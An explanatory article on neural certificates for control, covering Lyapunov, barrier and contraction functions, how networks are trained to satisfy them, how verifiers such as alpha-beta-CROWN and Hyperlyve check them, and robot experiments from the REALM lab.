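# Neural certificates: learning Lyapunov, barrier and contraction functions for provably safe control

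## What does a control certificate prove, and how does a neural network learn one?

A neural certificate is a neural network that serves as a mathematical proof about a machine under automatic control. The network takes in the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and returns a number or a small table of numbers. If that output satisfies certain inequalities throughout a region of states, then every motion starting in a suitable part of the region settles where it should, stays out of danger or converges to a planned path. The mathematics goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 doctoral dissertation. Researchers began using neural networks to find such proofs much later, and the approach spread in robotics from about 2018, when learned controllers performed well but had no guarantees. Neural certificates are also relevant to guaranteed-safe AI, an AI safety programme that seeks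 quantitative safety guarantees relative to an explicit model of the world.

*Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys the field under three headings: Lyapunov functions for stability, barrier functions for safety and contraction metrics for tracking a path. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a broader review, still refers readers to that survey.

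Lyapunov, barrier and contraction certificates all use the same few concepts. The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at an instant. The dynamics x' = f(x, u) give the state's rate of change when the machine takes action u, such as a torque or thrust. A controller, or policy, is a rule u = π(x) that picks an action for each state. Putting this rule into the dynamics gives the closed-loop system x' = f(x, π(x)), in which the starting state determines the whole future path, or trajectory. A simulation follows one trajectory at a time, but a certificate covers them all without anyone having to solve the equation, because its inequalities involve only single states and the direction of motion at each.

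The one-dimensional system x' = x³ + u can illustrate each kind of certificate. Without control, any nonzero state moves away from zero, and it speeds up as it gets farther away. The controller u = −x gives the closed loop x' = x³ − x = −x(1 − x²). The state then returns to zero if it starts within |x| < 1, but escapes to infinity if it starts at |x| > 1, where the cubic term is larger than the linear one.

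### Stability, safety and tracking

A Lyapunov function V works like stored energy. It equals zero at the goal, is positive at every other state in the region, and falls along every trajectory. The chain rule turns that last condition into a statement about single states:

V'(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 for every x in the region except the goal,

where ∇V is the gradient of V. A quantity that keeps falling and cannot pass below zero has to level off, and the goal is the only state where it may do so. If V' is merely never positive, the state stays near the goal but need not reach it. With V = x², the example gives V' = 2x(x³ − x) = −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative whenever 0 < |x| < 1.

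*The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) gives the exact rule for which starting states the guarantee covers. They must lie in a sublevel set, meaning all states with V(x) ≤ c, that fits wholly inside the region where V decreases. A trajectory that starts in such a set cannot leave, because V would have to rise above c, so it converges. The certified region of attraction is the largest such set. Dawson and colleagues state the theorem more loosely, for every starting state in the region where the inequality holds, but a trajectory can leave that region while V is still falling and enter states where the inequality has not been checked. Suppose an engineer has checked the example only for −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.95. The largest set of the form x² ≤ c inside that interval is |x| ≤ 0.5, so the states between 0.5 and 0.95 are not certified, even though the system does converge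 from them. Richards and colleagues call this a shape mismatch, and it is one reason to want a V with flexible level sets.

Safety is a weaker demand than convergence, since the state has only to keep out of an unsafe set. A barrier function h draws a line between the two: h ≤ 0 at every starting state, h > 0 at every unsafe state, and

h'(x) ≤ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often just a positive constant times h. On the boundary h = 0 the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot rise and the trajectory cannot cross. Deeper inside, the inequality lets the state drift towards the boundary, but the permitted speed shrinks to nothing on the way. (Many authors flip the sign and make h positive on the safe side, as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) does.) Any Lyapunov function supplies barriers for free: subtract a constant. In the example h = x²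 − 0.81 has the same derivative as V, and with α(h) = h the inequality holds out to about |x| = 0.966. A state that starts within |x| ≤ 0.9 therefore remains there.

Neither certificate says much about a drone on a moving path, where there is no fixed goal to settle at. Contraction theory compares trajectories with one another instead. Take two that lie a tiny displacement δ apart. The displacement changes at rate Aδ, where A is the matrix of partial derivatives of the closed-loop dynamics. Now measure its squared length as δᵀMδ, where M(x) is a positive definite matrix that may vary with the state. The contraction condition is

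M' + AᵀM + MA + 2λM ⪯ 0,

meaning that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue; M' is the rate of change of M along the trajectory. Differentiating δᵀMδ shows why this works: the condition forces the squared length to shrink at rate 2λ or faster, hence the length at rate λ. Adding up the small lengths along a curve between two trajectories then bounds the distance between them by √(b/a) · e^(−λt) times the curve's initial length, where a and b are lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues of M.

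Preciado (2026) points out in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* that this last step requires the whole connecting curve, not just its two ends, to stay in the checked region as it flows. A convex region that no trajectory leaves meets this requirement.

In the example, A = 3x² − 1, so the constant metric M = 1 requires λ ≤ 1 − 3x². On |x| ≤ 0.5, which is convex and which no trajectory leaves, this gives a rate of 0.25. The constant metric fails past |x| ≈ 0.577 because trajectories there can move apart before they converge. The state moves toward zero at speed 0.171 from x = 0.9 but at only 0.093 from x = 0.95, so the gap between these two trajectories grows at first, although both end at zero. A metric that varies with the state, M(x) = 1/(1 − x²)³, satisfies the condition with λ = 1 on |x| ≤ 0.9. The bound on the distance between trajectories then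 includes a factor √(b/a) of about 12, which allows for the early separation. Finding such a metric is not always worth the effort. Preciado used constant metrics to certify a polynomial benchmark and the smallest region tried on a physical model.

Contraction can show that trajectories converge on each other and can bound the effect of a disturbance, neither of which a Lyapunov function readily does. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) uses the system x' = −x + eᵗ to show that trajectories can converge on each other while all of them go to infinity. It also proves that a disturbance of size at most d leaves an eventual error of at most (d/λ)√(b/a). In the example, with M = 1, a steady disturbance of up to 0.01 shifts the state by at most 0.04 in the long run.

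### Certificates that yield a controller

The certificates so far verify a controller that has already been chosen. A control Lyapunov function or control barrier function instead shows that at every state some available action satisfies the inequality, without specifying which action to take. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) presents control barrier functions as the safety counterpart of Sontag's earlier control Lyapunov functions.

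For many machines the action enters the dynamics linearly, x' = f(x) + g(x)u, and then h' is linear in u as well. That makes the choice of action a quadratic program, a small convex optimisation that a computer can solve at each instant:

minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −α(h(x)).

Here u_ref is the action another controller proposes, and that controller needs no guarantees of its own. Engineers call the program a safety filter because it changes the proposal as little as the barrier inequality allows. In the example with h = x² − 0.81 and α(h) = h, the filter passes any proposal up to 0.435 when x = 0.5. At x = 0.9 it passes nothing above −0.729, so it replaces a proposal of zero with −0.729. A motor limited to 0.5 in either direction could not deliver that action, and h would not be a control barrier function for that motor, because the condition requires an action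 within the actuator's limits.

The same program with V in place of h turns a control Lyapunov function into a stabilising controller. The program can also impose both inequalities at once, with the barrier inequality as a hard constraint and a penalty for violating the Lyapunov inequality. Dawson and colleagues warn that this combination can deadlock when no safe direction leads closer to the goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) characterises other side effects of filtering in systems whose original controller would have brought every state to the goal. Once filtered, these systems can have unwanted resting points, unbounded trajectories or endless cycles.

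### Why certificates were hard to find

Mathematicians of the mid-twentieth century proved that every stable system has a Lyapunov function. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013) remark in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* that those theorems give little practical help in finding one. Linear systems are an exception, since V = xᵀPx always works and a standard equation yields the matrix P. For most other systems, engineers relied on physical intuition about energy and on lucky guesses about the functional form. Ahmadi and Parrilo also proved that deciding stability is strongly NP-hard even for systems with cubic dynamics, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

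Sum-of-squares optimisation automated the search for Lyapunov functions for polynomial systems. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative. Testing whether a polynomial of degree four is ever negative is NP-hard, whereas testing whether it is a sum of squares is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that existing solvers handle efficiently. The engineer fixes a degree, requires both V and −V' to be sums of squares, and uses the solver to find the coefficients. Apart from numerical error, the result proves both conditions over the whole state space, without sampling.

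The method requires polynomial dynamics, so a pendulum's sine term needs an approximation or a change of coordinates. The number of terms also grows steeply with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients in two variables and 1,820 in twelve. The problem is convex only when one searches for the certificate or the controller separately. Searching for both together makes it nonconvex and often causes numerical trouble, according to Dawson and colleagues.

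Polynomials can also fail outright. Consider

x₁' = −x₁ + x₁x₂, x₂' = −x₂.

Every trajectory of the system x₁' = −x₁ + x₁x₂, x₂' = −x₂ converges to the origin, and V = ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂² proves it. If a = x₁²/(1 + x₁²), which lies between 0 and 1, then V' = −2[(x₂ − a/2)² + a(1 − a/4)], which is negative everywhere except at the origin. Yet no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for this system on the whole plane. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) solves the equations to show why. Before x₁ shrinks, it can grow exponentially with the starting value of x₂. It reaches about 810 from the point (1, 10) and nearly nine million from (1, 20). The starting value of a polynomial V would grow only polynomially with x₂, too slowly to stay above the values V takes later. The logarithm avoids this problem because it grows much more slowly than x₁.

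*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) cites results of this kind as a motive for using neural networks, and *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) takes this system as its motivating example. The system supports the case for neural networks less than it appears to, because a short formula can serve as the certificate without any network. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) also notes that the system has a quadratic Lyapunov function near the origin, and that polynomials always suffice for proving exponential stability on a bounded region. Neural certificates operate on bounded regions; *Hyperlyve* works on a box from −10 to 10 in each variable.

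In *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026) gave a newer counterexample, a cubic system in two variables that is stable everywhere but has no polynomial Lyapunov function even in a tiny neighbourhood of the origin. They checked the main result in the proof language Lean 4. This system too has an explicit Lyapunov function, (x² + y²) · exp(−10xy/(x² + y²)). But the theorem rules out every real-analytic function, meaning one that equals its own power series near each point. Networks with the common tanh activation are real-analytic, so they fail at the origin just as polynomials do. In practice, researchers often exclude a small ball around the goal from the check, which removes the obstacle for both networks and polynomials.

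### Training a network to satisfy the inequalities

Neural networks are therefore a practical choice because they offer one flexible family of functions for dynamics with or without sines or friction terms, and one training procedure for all three certificates. The tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, likewise builds on the observation that stability, safety and contraction all reduce to inequalities that must hold over a set of states.

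Write each requirement as cᵢ(x, V) ≤ 0. For the decrease of a Lyapunov function, c is simply V'. Training then proceeds by drawing N states x₁, …, x_N at random from the region and adjusting the network's weights by gradient descent to reduce

L = Σᵢ (αᵢ/N) Σⱼ max(cᵢ(xⱼ, V), 0).

For each requirement, a state adds nothing to this loss if it meets the requirement, and otherwise adds the size of the violation times a weight αᵢ that the engineer tunes by hand. No human has to label the data, because the inequalities determine whether each state is a violation. Zero loss does not prove that the certificate is valid, because the requirements could still fail at states between the samples.

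Even a training loss of zero can be meaningless. Chang and colleagues use a loss with three parts: the average of max(−V, 0), the average of max(V', 0), and V(0)². A network that outputs zero everywhere has zero loss but certifies nothing. Some designs rule out such solutions by construction. Richards and colleagues set V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), where φ is a network whose layers map only the zero input to zero, so V is positive away from the goal whatever the weights. In continuous time V needs a derivative, so smooth activations such as tanh suit it better. In discrete time V only needs to be continuous, so the piecewise-linear ReLU also works.

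According to Dawson and colleagues, Prokhorov proposed neural networks for Lyapunov functions in 1994 and Serpen recast the task as minimising a loss in 2005, but neither demonstrated a learned certificate. In 2018 Richards and colleagues trained a neural Lyapunov function for a given controller on a simulated pendulum, gradually expanding a sublevel set of the function towards the true region of attraction.

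In 2019, Chang and colleagues were the first to learn the controller and certificate together. This requires only a small change to gradient descent, because the controller's parameters enter the same loss and each step adjusts both networks. They started the controller from a standard linear design, since random starting values rarely worked. A solver searched for states that violated the certificate's conditions and added them to the training set, which is known as a learner-verifier loop. They reported regions of attraction 300 to 600 per cent larger than the linear design's. On their pendulum, the Lyapunov inequalities held out to distance 6 from the upright position, but only a sublevel set inside that region is a certified region of attraction, so the figure is not directly comparable with the sum-of-squares region, which was 1.75 by 1.2 across.

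A joint search can also learn from an expert controller that is too slow to run on the machine's computer, by adding a loss term that penalises departures from it. If there is a reward to maximise, as in reinforcement learning, training can combine it with the certificate loss. Another option is to learn a control Lyapunov or control barrier function without an explicit controller, and find the actions by solving the quadratic program.

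Dawson and colleagues use that last approach for an inverted pendulum, whose state is an angle and an angular velocity and whose action is a torque. V is a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the training set is 10,000 states drawn uniformly from a box. At each sampled state they solve a relaxed quadratic program, in which the controller may miss the required decrease by an amount r, which is penalized. The loss combines V at the goal, the average of r multiplied by a large weight, and two estimates of how far V falls short of the required decrease. The r term trains V towards a shape for which a suitable torque exists. In the plotted simulations, the resulting controller brings the pendulum upright, and V falls along the way.

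The barrier example is a satellite that must stay close enough to a target to observe it but far enough away to avoid a collision. The state has six components, the barrier function h has two layers of 256 units, and the training set is 100,000 states with safe and unsafe labels. Two loss terms push h below zero on the safe states and above zero on the unsafe ones, and a third penalises states where the safety filter has no solution. In the plotted trajectory, the satellite drops below its target, circles up to a fixed point and stays within both distance limits throughout.

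The survey's example for contraction is a ground vehicle with too little computing power to run its expert controller, which plans ahead by optimisation. Two small networks, each with two layers of 32 units, learn a metric and a copy of the expert that needs less computation, using 10,000 examples. The copy receives only the current point of the reference path, while the expert received a full second of the path ahead. The copy still tracked a path that was not in the training data, and the vehicle's distance from that path, measured with the learned metric, shrank exponentially. As with the pendulum and the satellite, the evidence is a simulated run, not a check of the inequalities at every state.

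## How can a learned certificate be checked at every state?

A training loss of zero proves only that the certificate's conditions hold at the sampled states. In the earlier system x' = x³ − x with V = x², samples from |x| ≤ 0.95 show no violation, yet at x = 1.05 V' is about +0.23 and the state diverges to infinity. Wider sampling would soon expose this violation, because V' is positive wherever |x| > 1. But a network with thousands of weights can also violate the conditions in a small region between neighbouring samples, which is much harder to find by sampling.

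Random samples can support a probabilistic guarantee, but a deterministic one has to cover every state. If violations fill a fraction p of the region, then N fresh, independent samples all miss them with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). Ten thousand samples with no violations therefore give 99.9 per cent confidence that p is below 0.07 per cent, however many dimensions the state has. But p measures only the volume of the violations. In six dimensions, a box nearly 30 per cent as wide as the region in every direction fills only 0.07 per cent of it, and the controller may steer the machine into that box.

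### Grids and margins

The simplest deterministic check combines a grid with a bound on the slope of V'. Suppose V' changes by at most L per unit of distance (L is a Lipschitz constant), and no state is farther than τ from a grid point. If V' is at most −Lτ at every grid point, it cannot rise above zero between grid points. On the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 in the example, the slope of V' never exceeds 1.09 in magnitude, and the highest value of V' is −0.077, at x = 0.2. Six points spaced 0.12 apart leave no state more than 0.06 from a grid point. V' can rise by less than 0.066 over that distance, so six evaluations are enough to prove that V decreases across the whole interval.

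A grid with six points per axis has about 2.2 billion points in twelve dimensions, the number of state dimensions in a typical drone model. Learned certificates usually need far more than six points per axis. Preciado measured the ratio of margin to slope bound for contraction metrics in two dimensions and used it to estimate that a check would need 250,000 grid points in two dimensions, 240 billion in four and about 4 × 10¹⁷ in six. The estimates for four and six dimensions assume that the ratio stays the same, which nobody has tested.

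The margin also vanishes at the goal, where V' is zero by definition. With the same slope bound, moving the left end of the interval from 0.2 to 0.02 raises the number of points from six to more than 500, and no finite grid can cover the interval all the way to x = 0. Many methods therefore exclude a small neighbourhood of the goal and prove only practical stability, meaning that the state comes close to the goal and stays close but need not converge to it. Proving convergence takes a separate argument near the goal, where the system is almost linear and a quadratic V often works.

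### The learner-verifier loop

A failed check is useful for training if it returns counterexamples, the states that caused the failure. The learner-verifier loop adds them to the training set and repeats until a check of the whole region succeeds. Only the final check has to be rigorous, so many researchers look for counterexamples with a quick gradient search and run the slower verifier only on candidates for which the search finds none.

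The loop of training and checking may never finish. Preciado traced one cause to a mismatch between the two steps. The grid check requires a margin of Lτ, and if training uses a smaller one, a candidate can have zero loss at every state and still fail the check, so more training changes nothing. With a grid of 121 × 121 points on a two-dimensional system, 19 of 20 runs stalled. When the training margin was raised to match, all 20 runs diverged, because the candidates became steeper and the required margin grew with them. On a grid of 2,001 × 2,001 points, the more elaborate training rule succeeded in 19 of 20 runs and a simpler rule with a fixed margin succeeded in all 20, so the finer grid had solved the problem and the elaborate rule had no measurable benefit.

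Another way to help the verifier is to build positivity into the network, as Richards and colleagues did. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where the design of the network G keeps the distance between any two outputs within μ and ν times the distance between the inputs. It follows that V lies between (μ²/2)‖x‖² and (ν²/2)‖x‖². The lower bound guarantees positivity, so the verifier has only the decrease condition left to check.

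### Mixed-integer programming and SMT solving

For that remaining condition, Ledesma Martin and Pauli use mixed-integer programming, which optimises over continuous and yes-or-no variables together. It suits ReLU networks because each ReLU unit outputs max(z, 0) and so is either on or off. They divide the region into cells and bound every z over each cell. A unit whose z cannot change sign there is simply linear. For any other unit, with z between l < 0 and u > 0, they introduce a binary variable a and encode the output y exactly:

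y − s = z, 0 ≤ y ≤ ua, 0 ≤ s ≤ −l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces s = 0 and y = z, while a = 0 forces y = 0. The solver then maximises the change in V over one time step, and a negative maximum certifies the cell. With k undecided units there are up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns, although a good solver rules out most of them without checking each one. Linear upper and lower bounds replace nonlinear dynamics such as a sine. This can make the solver reject a valid certificate but never accept an invalid one.

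Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested certificates of about 340 parameters on an inverted pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path, each with two state variables. Training and checking took a few minutes. On the pendulum, their structured network, which is more flexible than a plain quadratic V, certified 2.2 times as much area on average. On the path-following task, the two certified similar areas at first, but the quadratic certified 2.3 times as much as the network once the researchers extended the check beyond the training region.

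An SMT solver instead searches the region for a state with V' ≥ 0. Solvers such as dReal, which Chang and colleagues used, can handle sines, exponentials and tanh networks. If dReal returns "unsat", no such state exists and the certificate is valid. Its other answer, "delta-sat", means only that a solution exists once every inequality is loosened by a small tolerance δ. The state it returns may have V' = −δ/2, which satisfies the decrease condition, so the answer is inconclusive. With δ = 0.001 in the example, false alarms can occur anywhere within about 0.022 of the goal, which is a second reason to exclude a neighbourhood of the goal.

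For a long time, both approaches worked only on tiny networks. The 2023 journal version of the field's main survey gave figures of 16 neurons for one mixed-integer method and 30 for SMT solving, and reported no method that was effective above 100 neurons.

### Bound propagation

The verifier α,β-CROWN gives up exact encoding and uses fast bounds that it can refine. Its task is to prove F(x) > 0 over a box of states, where F might be −V'. It proceeds in three steps:

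1. It encloses each nonlinear operation in F between two linear functions and combines these into a single affine lower bound, F(x) ≥ aᵀx + b, valid throughout the box.
2. It computes the minimum of that bound directly, by taking the lower limit of every coordinate with a positive coefficient and the upper limit of every other coordinate.
3. If the minimum is positive, the box is finished. If not, the verifier splits the box and repeats the process on the parts, where the linear functions fit more closely.

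In the running example, F = 2x² − 2x⁴, and the interval [0.2, 0.8] needs one split. A tangent at the midpoint bounds x² from below, and a chord bounds x⁴ from above. On [0.2, 0.8] this gives F ≥ 0.64x − 0.231, whose minimum is −0.103, so the bound doesn't settle whether F is positive. On [0.2, 0.5] the bound becomes 0.994x − 0.167, with minimum 0.032, and on [0.5, 0.8] it becomes 0.286x + 0.187, with minimum 0.33. Both minimums are positive, which proves the decrease on the whole interval.

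Each step is simple arithmetic on many boxes, so it suits graphics processors. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, one graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, whereas SMT and mixed-integer solvers make little use of them. The number of boxes can still grow very quickly with dimension, and the verifier returns "unknown" when it runs out of time.

Bound propagation can also certify a region of attraction directly. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) adopts a condition from Lujie Yang and colleagues, which requires that at every state x in a box, either V(x) ≥ c, or V falls by a fixed proportion and the next state is still in the box. Verifying this condition proves that every trajectory starting in the part of the box where V < c stays there and converges.

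Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, address controllers that may not be retrained, such as one that a vendor submits to a regulator. They train an invertible network to change the coordinates of the state so that trajectories cannot leave a box in the new coordinates, which corresponds to a curved region of the original state space. α,β-CROWN then checks that every state in the box is still in it one time step later. The method found a proven set for all 45 test systems, while a baseline adapted from Yang's joint training of controller and certificate found none.

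### Hyperlyve: checking one linear piece at a time

Yarbrough and colleagues first built Hyperlyve for networks with a single hidden layer, then extended it to deeper networks in a November 2026 paper. The tool relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. The boundaries where a network's units switch on or off divide the state space into flat-sided regions, and within each region V equals gᵀx + b for a fixed vector g. Hyperlyve lists all the regions and checks each one separately.

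To check that V is positive, the program needs to evaluate it only at the corners of each region, because a linear function on a flat-sided region takes its minimum at a corner. For the decrease condition, V' = g · f(x), where g, the gradient of V, is constant within each region, so only the dynamics f can be nonlinear. A verifier that treats the region as a whole must bound V and f together, and the errors compound. Hyperlyve bounds f alone, tightens the result with a small linear program because the regions rarely line up with the axes, and splits the regions further if necessary. V has no derivative on the boundaries between regions, but Yarbrough and colleagues prove that strict decrease inside every region is enough.

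A linear function cannot have an isolated minimum inside a region, so the goal must lie at a corner where several regions meet. The researchers ensure this by fixing the first layer's biases at zero.

The program lists the regions by starting in one and crossing its faces into the neighbours. It works layer by layer. Each region of one layer contains its own separate set of regions from the next, so many processor cores can work without coordinating. On a benchmark network for aircraft collision avoidance, with 39,835 regions, Hyperlyve took 8 seconds, while the other two tools took 350 and 1,212. The advertised 150-fold speed-up is relative to the slower one. On three networks with few regions, one of the other tools was faster than Hyperlyve. On the largest network, with 6.4 million regions in eight dimensions, Hyperlyve finished in under 16 minutes and both other tools exceeded the one-hour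 limit.

Yarbrough and colleagues also compared complete learner-verifier loops. The table gives average times in seconds for Hyperlyve, for two tools that use dReal (Fossil 2.0 and LyZNet), and for a two-stage method that uses α,β-CROWN.

| System | State variables | Fossil 2.0 | LyZNet | Two-stage method | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁' = −x₁ + x₁x₂, x₂' = −x₂ | 2 | 11.6 | 225 | 410 | 8.3 |
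| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | over 3,600 | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Two-link arm with neural controller | 4 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | failed | 3,194 |
| Epidemic model, 3 nodes | 3 | 2.6 | 150 | not run | 7.0 |
| Epidemic model, 10 nodes | 10 | over 3,600 | not run | not run | 77 |

The number of state variables does not predict difficulty well. The ten-variable epidemic model took 77 seconds with a certificate of 107 regions, while the four-variable arm took 53 minutes with 3,010. Hyperlyve also excludes a much smaller neighbourhood of the goal, with a radius of 10⁻⁶, compared with about 10⁻⁴ for Fossil 2.0 and 10⁻² for LyZNet. It returns a counterexample from every faulty region. In an early round on the Lorenz system, it found 221 in 12 seconds, whereas α,β-CROWN stopped after the first. So far, Hyperlyve works only with existing controllers.

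As with any Lyapunov function, the guarantee covers only a sublevel set of V that fits inside the box where Hyperlyve checked V. Yarbrough and colleagues overstate their result when they describe it as stability throughout the chosen box. In the first system of the table, the trajectory from (1, 10) goes far outside the box of ±10. LyZNet and the two-stage method report regions of attraction, so the volume of Hyperlyve's box can't be fairly compared with the volumes of those regions.

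The same paper shows that checking whether a ReLU network is positive everywhere except at the goal is co-NP-complete, and so is checking the decrease condition. One violating state is enough to refute a certificate, but no comparably short proof of validity is known for every valid one. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve all cases in polynomial time. The positivity check is easy once the corners of all the regions are known, so its difficulty lies in finding them. These hardness results are for the worst case, and the certificates that Hyperlyve produced in these tests had between 37 and 10,868 regions.

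### Contraction metrics and inaccurate models

Contraction is harder to check because the condition involves a whole matrix at each state, and the matrix includes derivatives of the controller, which a ReLU controller lacks at its kinks. In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing pairs of nearby states. For a system that moves from x to f(x) in one step, they require

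(f(x) − f(y))ᵀ M(f(x)) (f(x) − f(y)) ≤ ρ² (x − y)ᵀ M(x) (x − y)

for some ρ < 1 and every y within a small distance of x. This is an ordinary inequality between numbers, which α,β-CROWN can handle. The price is that the verifier must search over x and the displacement y − x together, which doubles the number of dimensions.

Li and colleagues tested four systems with two state variables each. The learned metrics covered between 89 and 100 per cent of the known region of attraction. Three of the checks took between one and five minutes, but the check for the pendulum with a neural controller took 5.8 hours. A constant metric covered 14 to 34 per cent on the first three systems and nothing useful on the pendulum. The comparison favours the learned metrics, however, because they took each constant metric from a quadratic Lyapunov function and did not search for a better one.

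In Preciado's tests on a polynomial benchmark, a network with six tanh units needed a grid of 64 million points, and even then only 13 of 20 runs succeeded. The constant metric with 12 and 1 on its diagonal certifies the same region at the same rate, and this can be proved by checking two small matrices by hand. Preciado also studied a two-machine power system that Li and colleagues had used in discrete time. On the smallest region, both a constant metric and the networks succeeded. On the next larger region, that constant metric failed, and so did all 60 trained networks. When Preciado allowed the verifier eight times as many boxes, two of the networks passed, so they had been valid all along and had failed only because the original limit on boxes was too low.

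All these proofs are about the engineer's equations, and a real machine will differ from them. A margin in the certificate can absorb some of the difference. In the one-dimensional example, an unknown disturbance d adds 2xd to V'. V still decreases throughout 0.2 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.8 as long as |d| is below 0.192, so every trajectory that starts within 0.8 of the goal ends up within 0.2 of it.

Preciado derives a similar budget for contraction. Suppose the true dynamics are f(x) + d(x), where d has size at most δ₀ and its matrix of partial derivatives has size at most δ₁. If the left side of the contraction condition is below zero by a margin η, the certificate remains valid whenever

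η > μ₁δ₀ + 2bδ₁.

Here b is the upper bound on the eigenvalues of M, and μ₁ measures how fast M varies from state to state. For a constant metric μ₁ is zero, which is another advantage of using one.

The permitted errors are small in practice. One certified metric for the polynomial benchmark was guaranteed to tolerate a particular disturbance only up to about 0.003, roughly a two-thousandth of the system's top speed. Sampling suggested that the metric still worked at four times that level, so the formula is conservative. Preciado also fitted a model to 300 observations of the benchmark and certified a metric for the fitted model. The model's errors, about 0.0005 in both value and slope, took up 95 per cent of the margin. Preciado could compute those errors only because the true equations were known. Measurements alone cannot determine δ₁, since a model can match the system at every measured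 state and still have the wrong slope in between.

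## What have neural certificates achieved on robots?

Most neural certificates run on robots have never been verified over every state, usually because the network is too large or because the robot acts on sensor readings for which nobody has an exact model. The evidence for them therefore comes mainly from experiments that measure how often the robot collides, how often it reaches its goal and how long it takes to compute an action.

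Much of this work comes from Chuchu Fan's REALM lab at MIT. The lab's research summary, *Certified Learning for Control*, lists open questions, including how to certify large teams of robots, how much of the dynamics one needs to know, and whether certificates can cover controllers that work from camera images.

### Single robots

One of the lab's robots drives through a cluttered room to a beacon without a map. It carries a Lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest surface along a fan of laser rays, and it also measures its range and bearing to the beacon. A barrier function of the robot's position would be valid for only one arrangement of obstacles, so Dawson and colleagues made both certificates functions of the sensor readings:

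h = N₁(Lidar readings) − d + d₀, V = N₂(ρ, φ) + ρ² + (1 − cos φ)/2.

Here N₁ and N₂ are networks, d is the distance to the nearest Lidar point, d₀ is a constant, and ρ and φ are the range and bearing to the beacon. The terms outside the networks give training a sensible start because they make h rise near obstacles and V fall towards the goal. The researchers trained both functions in a single randomly generated environment.

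The controller chooses an action by predicting the next Lidar scan, which it does by shifting the current one. The predicted readings do not depend linearly on the action, so the controller searches a set of candidate actions instead of solving the usual quadratic program. In its goal-seeking mode, it requires both the barrier and the Lyapunov inequality. If an obstacle blocks every action that satisfies both, it switches to an exploring mode, which keeps the barrier inequality and suspends the Lyapunov one. The robot then moves around the obstacle at a roughly constant value of the barrier function h, with some randomness, until it finds a state from which the Lyapunov function V can safely decrease again.

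The robot crossed environments that were not in its training data, both in simulation and in a laboratory. During the laboratory run, someone threw a new obstacle in front of it, and the robot steered around it. It needed no retraining, because h depends on the current scan and changes as soon as something new appears there. This was a single demonstration. Shifting the last scan accounts for the robot's own motion but not for an object in flight, so even a fully checked h would not have guaranteed that the robot would avoid the obstacle.

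The survey's other case study is a simulated car with seven state variables, whose model includes tyre friction and the shift of load between the axles. Sum-of-squares methods fail on it for numerical reasons, even after a polynomial approximation. Dawson and colleagues trained a control Lyapunov function with two layers of 64 units, starting from the quadratic function for the linearised car. They measured the state relative to the path, which makes the path's curvature an unknown in the dynamics, so they trained on the sharpest left and right turns. The Lyapunov inequality is linear in the curvature, so an action that satisfies it at both extremes also satisfies it for every curvature in between.

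*Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Dawson, Qin and colleagues, 2021) compared such controllers with robust model-predictive control, which plans several steps ahead under uncertainty, applies the first action and then plans again. On the seven-state car, the learned controller took 9.6 milliseconds per action and the predictive controller took 336.5. But the learned controller's tracking error was 1.03, compared with 0.16 for the predictive controller, and it was also less accurate on a nine-state quadrotor. The abstract's claim that the learned controllers match or exceed robust predictive control is therefore too strong. However, the predictive controller was supposed to act every 100 milliseconds and could not have kept up on a real car, so the researchers slowed the simulation down to let it finish.

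*Learning Certified Control using Contraction Metric* (2020) trains a path-tracking controller and a contraction metric together. The controller tracked paths more closely than the methods it was compared with and ran much faster than predictive control. The method needs known dynamics that are linear in the action. *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (2023) describes needing exact dynamics as a common weakness of learned certificates.

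### Teams of robots

A certificate for the joint state of a team would need more inputs with every robot added. *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021) avoids this with a barrier function that each agent evaluates separately. Because all the agents have the same dynamics, they can all use the same trained function. According to the survey, the method controlled more than 1,000 agents.

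The lab's later method, *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024), represents the team as a graph that links each robot to the neighbours and obstacles within its sensing range. The barrier and the controller are both graph neural networks, which accept any number of neighbours. Zhang, So and colleagues prove that a single barrier of this kind certifies a team of any size if it satisfies the barrier conditions. Training does not guarantee that these conditions hold, and they tested the trained candidate in simulation.

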